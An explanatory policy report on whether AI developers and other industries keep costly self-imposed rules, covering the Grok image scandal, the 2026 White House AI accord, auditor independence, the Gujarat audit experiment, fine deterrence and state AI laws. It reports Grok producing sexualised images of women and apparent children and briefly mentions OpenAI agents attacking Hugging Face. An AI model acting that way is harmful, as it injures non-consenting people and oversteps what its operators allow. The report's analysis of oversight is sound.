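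The dispute also brought Anthropic publicity and new users, so it is unclear whether the company lost out overall. But it could have kept the contract by giving way, and it knew in advance what it was likely to lose by refusing. This makes the dispute one of the better examples of a developer enforcing its own rule against its interests.

xAI did the opposite with Grok, its chatbot, which is built into Musk's social network X. The company's acceptable use policy bans pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. In late December 2025 X made it easy for users to alter photographs that other people had posted by asking Grok, and thousands of users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis. Some of the pictures were of children.

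The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 of about 4.6 million images, and it counted adults in underwear or swimwear as well as more explicit pictures. Even if the estimate was ten times too high, Grok would have made more than 27,000 such images a day.

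The response went in stages:

- On 3 January Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This put the responsibility on users, although Grok was making the images.
- On 9 January X limited image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers. This reduced the flood, but it also meant that X was charging for a tool that people were using to break xAI's rules.
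- Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend, and on 12 January Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation.
- On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. California's attorney general announced an investigation the same day.

Reuters journalists tested Grok after the changes and found that it still produced sexualised pictures of people in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the person had not agreed.

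xAI had not needed an audit to discover the breach, because the images were appearing publicly on its sister company's website. It could have switched the feature off within hours. Instead it took about three weeks to forbid what its policy already banned, and the strictest change came after governments had begun to act. X and xAI had some reason to wait, since the feature was drawing users to both. Most of the harm fell on women and children who were not their customers.

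xAI's frontier safety policy was no help here. The company had missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final version and published one that August. It dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so only the usage policy covered these images.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of Musk's SpaceX. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its "four layers of controls and audits", which each company promises to set up:

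1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
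4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no penalty, government certificate or supervising agency, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out.

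AP notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The 2023 commitments included outside testing of models and roughly covered the accord's second layer. But when Wang and colleagues checked which companies had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority, only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, passed. The accord's board committee and its audit of the controls themselves go further than the 2023 commitments.

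The accord also has fewer members than the 2023 agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the meeting but didn't sign. Both of their companies had signed the earlier agreement.

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026), and the administration's AI task force adopted its charter later that month. The task force met the six companies on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

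| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

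The deadlines were still ahead in December, so it was too early to say whether any company had met them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The accord does at least make some failures visible, such as a company not having an auditor on 1 January. It is much harder to tell whether the auditor does a good job. Unlike the carmakers' braking commitment, the accord sets no numerical target or common test, and the AI companies will write their own minimum standards.

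### The dispute over the auditors

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the accord, partly because developers can choose an auditor without waiting for a government to license one. The libertarian think tank argues that rules like these can adapt as the technology changes, and that auditors may find faults before anyone gets hurt. If something goes wrong, the audit could help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. Cato also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break these public promises. It worries about how long voluntary rules can last and about the government's unclear role under the accord.

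Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that audits computer security and AI systems. She also supports outside audits, but objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do them or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, explains that two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and reports that state what the auditor did not examine. Her company sells accredited audits and would gain from such rules, but the history of other industries supports her argument.

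Outside verification of Energy Star products worked where the programme had chosen the verifier. Samsung, by contrast, could certify the Note7's batteries in its own laboratory. Under the accord, the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can replace it. The deadline makes this worse, since a company that had no auditor by 3 December had four weeks to find one, and a narrow contract is quicker to agree than a thorough one.

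The auditor will report its findings to the board committee, but nothing in the four layers requires the company to publish them, so outsiders may know even less about compliance than they did about compliance with the 2023 commitments. The committee's independence also depends on who can remove its members. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so a director who insisted on delaying a profitable model would need his support to stay on the board.

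Other critics doubt that the accord deals with the main problem. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. His colleague Shri Narayanan was more positive, and thought the accord left companies room to innovate in both safety and capability. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risk, because the American public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions.

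Pascal's point is weakest for harms that developers have already started paying for, such as a hack that leads the victim company to sue. It is much stronger for harms like Grok's images, whose victims are scattered. Those images fall outside the areas the accord names, so signing it did not commit xAI to anything new about them.

Zuckerberg told reporters after the meeting that the accord was "a start". But unlike the European carmakers that missed their CO2 target, the companies have little reason to fear a stricter federal law if they do badly. Earlier on the day of the signing, Trump promised to "never stifle" the technology's growth, and he continues to oppose federal legislation. The stronger legal pressure on the six companies comes from lawsuits and state AI laws, which an agreement with the White House cannot settle.

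## What makes a company's own rule hold when breaking it pays?

A company is most likely to keep a costly rule when somebody it doesn't control checks its conduct and can make a breach cost more than it earns. The best tests come from chemical plants, Indian factories and website privacy seals, where researchers could compare companies' promises or reports with independent measurements.

### Responsible Care without sanctions

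The American version of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's environmental and safety programme, demanded a lot on paper but punished nobody. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched it in October 1989, near the end of a decade in which the share of the public that viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% to 14%. Members had to adopt six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never had.

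King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They took the toxic emissions that plants must report to the EPA, weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, and compared each plant's total with the level predicted by its size and line of business. After 1990, members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small each year, but over the period it came to roughly a third of the typical difference between companies.

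In a separate comparison of total emissions, non-members sped up their annual reductions by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, and members by less than two. One possible reason is that campaigners and regulators turned their attention to companies outside the programme. King and Lenox also found that companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members, which is consistent with some of them joining to use the programme's good name as cover.

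The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own past, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on little data, because it uses only companies that joined or left during the study, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. Members may also have counted their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the slower companies were still improving.

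King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear utilities set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The Institute has no legal power to close a plant, but it has twice passed its own assessment of a member to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The threat of being reported put pressure on members that the chemical association's "velvet glove" could not. Self-regulation was also easier in the nuclear industry because it had far fewer companies and they competed less with each other.

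### Adding an outside auditor

By 2002 the chemical industry was arguing that the research described an old version of the programme. Terry Yosie, speaking for the industry in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), said that a modern management system had replaced the codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005 every member needed certification from an outside body.

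This change made it possible to test whether adding an auditor would make the program effective. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change. It also used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of certification from the traits of companies that choose to join. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions, and this result held under several different assumptions.

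Certification may still have had some effect. Plants tend to cut pollution in steps, for example by installing a scrubber, so their emissions change unevenly from year to year, which can make a modest improvement hard to detect. Certification may also have improved things other than emissions, such as emergency planning.

Still, the result makes sense, because an auditor of a management system mainly confirms that a company has procedures for setting and reviewing targets, so a company with unambitious targets can pass. Outside checking makes a company more likely to follow its rule, but it can't make the rule stricter.

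The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports that third parties audit nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. The 2024 edition showed a 2% increase over 2017 and a 14% rise in the number of facilities reporting such emissions. Neither edition's emissions figure is compared with one for non-members, so the figures can't show whether the audits helped.

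### When inspectors are watching

Government inspectors may matter more than private certifiers. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under an EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations.

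Plants were more likely to keep this promise when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were also significantly less likely to keep it.

The findings about threats and surveillance are compatible. A manager who volunteers because inspectors are around may want to fix problems before the inspectors find them, while one who signs up to escape a particular penalty has achieved that goal by signing. Another possible explanation is that regulators threaten the plants they think are worst, and those plants might have done badly whatever they promised. Short and Toffel did not assign inspections at random, so their data can't fully separate these explanations.

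A companion study by the same researchers, quoted in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), found that abnormal events that released toxic pollution fell on average at plants that committed to self-policing. But there was strong evidence of a fall only at plants with clean records, and none at plants with a history of problems.

The companion study also found that, on average, regulators reduced their scrutiny of plants that had promised to police themselves, though again the strong evidence came only from plants with clean records. Visiting those plants less often frees inspectors to go elsewhere. Cutting visits to plants with a history of problems would be riskier, since close surveillance seems to be part of what makes such promises work.

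### Who pays the auditor

Most companies that need an outside audit choose and pay the auditor. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested what happens when companies do neither.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state pollution regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants were paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost some 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

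Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years, those 233 plants worked under different rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor's fee came from a central fund and was set in advance at 45,000 rupees.
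- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were least likely to attract attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. They also narrowed the average gap between auditors' reports and the engineers' measurements by 50% to 70%.

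Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement did not come simply from better auditors signing up. Higher fees don't seem to explain it either, since Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly raised an auditor's costs by 26,000 rupees, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator kept for readings far above the limit. Its files for 2008 to 2011 linked 8,627 inspections to 4,269 actions, ranging from warning letters to orders cutting off a plant's electricity. Honest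 reports would have changed much less if the regulator had not acted on them.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. The changes also seem to depend on each other. Repeat measurements are a weak threat if a plant can choose its auditor, because an auditor known to be lenient will still find customers. Assigning auditors isn't enough either, since a plant can bribe its auditor if nobody repeats the measurements.

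Gujarat's auditors measured pollutants against a fixed limit, and a second team could repeat the reading days later. Many company rules are less definite. An auditor assessing an AI developer under the White House accord, for example, may have to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Another auditor could honestly disagree, so who picks the auditor matters even more.

### Privacy seals

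Website seals show the same problem from the customer's side. The company TRUSTe charged websites a fee to certify their privacy practices and let them display its seal.

Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results*, looked up ratings of about 515,000 popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for spyware and spam. According to Livingston, SiteAdvisor rated 2.5% of all the sites as bad, but 5.4% of the 874 with a TRUSTe seal. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites.

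He calls this *adverse selection*, meaning that a scheme attracts the participants it should keep out. A seal helps a dubious site much more than a well-known shop that people already trust, so dubious sites have the most reason to apply if the certifier doesn't look closely.

TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor wasn't an authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. TRUSTe also disputed the four examples Edelman had published. Two of the sites had left the programme, one had never been certified and had appeared on the customer list by mistake, and one was still certified. SiteAdvisor measured something different from what the seal covered, and Edelman disclosed that he sat on its advisory board. But few visitors who saw a privacy seal would have expected the site to install spyware.

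The fee alone doesn't explain the result. The Better Business Bureau ran a rival seal that also charged the websites it certified, from $225 to $5,000 a year, and SiteAdvisor rated only three of its 284 sites as bad, according to Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo*. Edelman credits the bureau's detailed checks on applicants, who also had to belong to a local branch. So a certifier paid by its customers can still be strict, although being strict will lose it some customers. But three is a small number, and a few more bad sites would have brought the rival seal's rate up to the average.

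TRUSTe had also promised to recheck every certified site each year. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, alleged that TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 (less than $200 for each check it allegedly missed) without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

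### How large a fine has to be

Consumer groups called the $200,000 in TRUSTe's settlement with the FTC "far too low to deter future violations". The FTC replied that it was "a significant portion" of what TRUSTe had received for the reviews it failed to do, as MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reports. The groups had the better argument, because a penalty that takes back only part of the gain leaves a company better off for having broken the rule, even if it is certain to be caught.

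Taking back the whole gain isn't enough either, unless detection is certain. If a company gains $10 million from a breach and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, a $10 million fine costs it $2 million on average, so it expects to come out $8 million ahead. For the breach not to pay, the fine must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection, here $10 million ÷ 0.2, or $50 million. In the earlier inequality, when preventing the harm costs only the lost profit, L must exceed g ÷ (p × d).

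The table shows how large a fine has to be to cancel a $10 million gain. In the last column, the fine comes five years later and is discounted at 10% a year.

| Chance of being caught | Fine needed if paid at once | Fine needed if paid after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $10 million | $16 million |
| 1 in 2 | $20 million | $32 million |
| 1 in 5 | $50 million | $81 million |
| 1 in 20 | $200 million | $322 million |

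A flat charge per breach, such as the British drug code's £5,000, can't deter a company that expects to earn more than that from a misleading advertisement, even if every breach is detected.

The fines in the bottom rows are hard to impose. Courts and legislators are reluctant to fine a company 20 times what it gained, and the company may not have the money. The prospect of such a large fine also gives it more reason to destroy evidence. Better detection avoids these problems, because raising the chance of being caught from one in twenty to one in two lowers the necessary fine from $200 million to $20 million. Unannounced repeat measurements, like those in Gujarat, and rewards for whistleblowers can both improve detection. The opioid wholesalers' settlement also relies on better detection.

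The calculation covers only what the company pays. A manager who could lose his job or go to prison may take a much smaller risk seriously.

### Turning a company's promise into law

The TRUSTe case relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices (Hunton, 2014). A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. So a company that is free to have no privacy policy can still break the law by publishing one and ignoring it. The FTC's chairwoman, Edith Ramirez, said the agency would not hesitate to act when companies "fail to live up to their promises to consumers".

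The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It usually gets an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook paid no fine when it accepted an order over broken privacy promises in 2012, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A company's first breach is therefore fairly cheap, unless a state sues under its own consumer law, as several have done with Meta.

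It is uncertain how well deception law fits AI developers' safety policies. The FTC would have to show that a broken promise mattered to customers. That should be easy if a developer told businesses that its agents would stay within their instructions. It would be harder if the promise was about safeguards during training. Few people consider those safeguards when they choose a chatbot, even though a failure could harm people who have never used one.

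On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The FTC drops many inquiries without bringing charges.

### State laws on AI developers

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so breaking their own policy is itself a violation, whether or not customers relied on it. Priest called this model firm-defined regulation. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it closer to SB 53, takes a similar approach, and Illinois lawmakers have followed with SB 315.

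| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers, with a similar revenue threshold |
| Must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework |
| Must report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
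| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 requires the framework to cover, among other subjects, how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, protects model weights and uses outside assessors. The law doesn't require an outside audit. It bans materially false statements about the developer's compliance. It also protects employees who report certain dangers, and their reports may be the best evidence for enforcing the law. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations.

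Those penalties are small for the companies concerned, and the fine alone is unlikely to stop a launch. A developer that just reaches the $500 million threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. By the calculation above, a $1 million fine with a 50% chance of detection cancels a gain of $500,000, and a few weeks' lead over a rival could be worth far more. The attorney general may be able to count several violations in one case, though, and an official finding that a developer broke its own safety policy could drive customers away.

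In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said that because OpenAI had treated the model as High for cyberattacks, the company's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its users, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that could also work by itself for long periods, and it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

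The accusation came from a campaign group and was not a finding by the attorney general. But the dispute was now about whether OpenAI had broken the law, when a year earlier it would have been about whether the company had been consistent. OpenAI had to explain what its policy meant.

### Will companies promise less?

If a company can be punished for breaking its published rules, it has a reason to publish vaguer ones. A lawyer reviewing a draft safety policy will want to change "we will pause training" to "we may consider appropriate measures". Vague wording can help a company defend itself, and in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's defence relied partly on ambiguity in its policy.

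In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, less than eight weeks after California's SB 53 began to make such pledges enforceable. Of the examples, this one has the timing that best fits the objection, since a company that expected it might have to break the pledge would have wanted it gone by then. But Anthropic said it dropped the pledge because its rivals were not stopping, and it had publicly supported SB 53, so the timing is weak evidence.

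Companies also write vague rules when they face no legal threat. In April 2025, before SB 53 had passed, OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its requirements. The Responsible Care codes let members set all their own targets, even though the text could not expose the association to sanctions. So some of the vagueness that critics would blame on the new laws would probably have appeared anyway.

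A developer can still weaken its safety framework under SB 53, but the framework must address every subject on the state's list, and the developer must publish any materially changed version, with its reasons, within 30 days. Large customers also push developers to make firmer commitments, since a business that gives an AI agent access to its systems may want a specific promise in the contract.

Neither protection controls how strict the policy is, because the developer still decides how dangerous a model has to be before a safeguard applies. In Gujarat the state had set the pollution limits, so once auditors told the truth, a plant had to clean up or risk a penalty. An AI developer whose auditors truthfully report that it is over its limit can change the limit instead.
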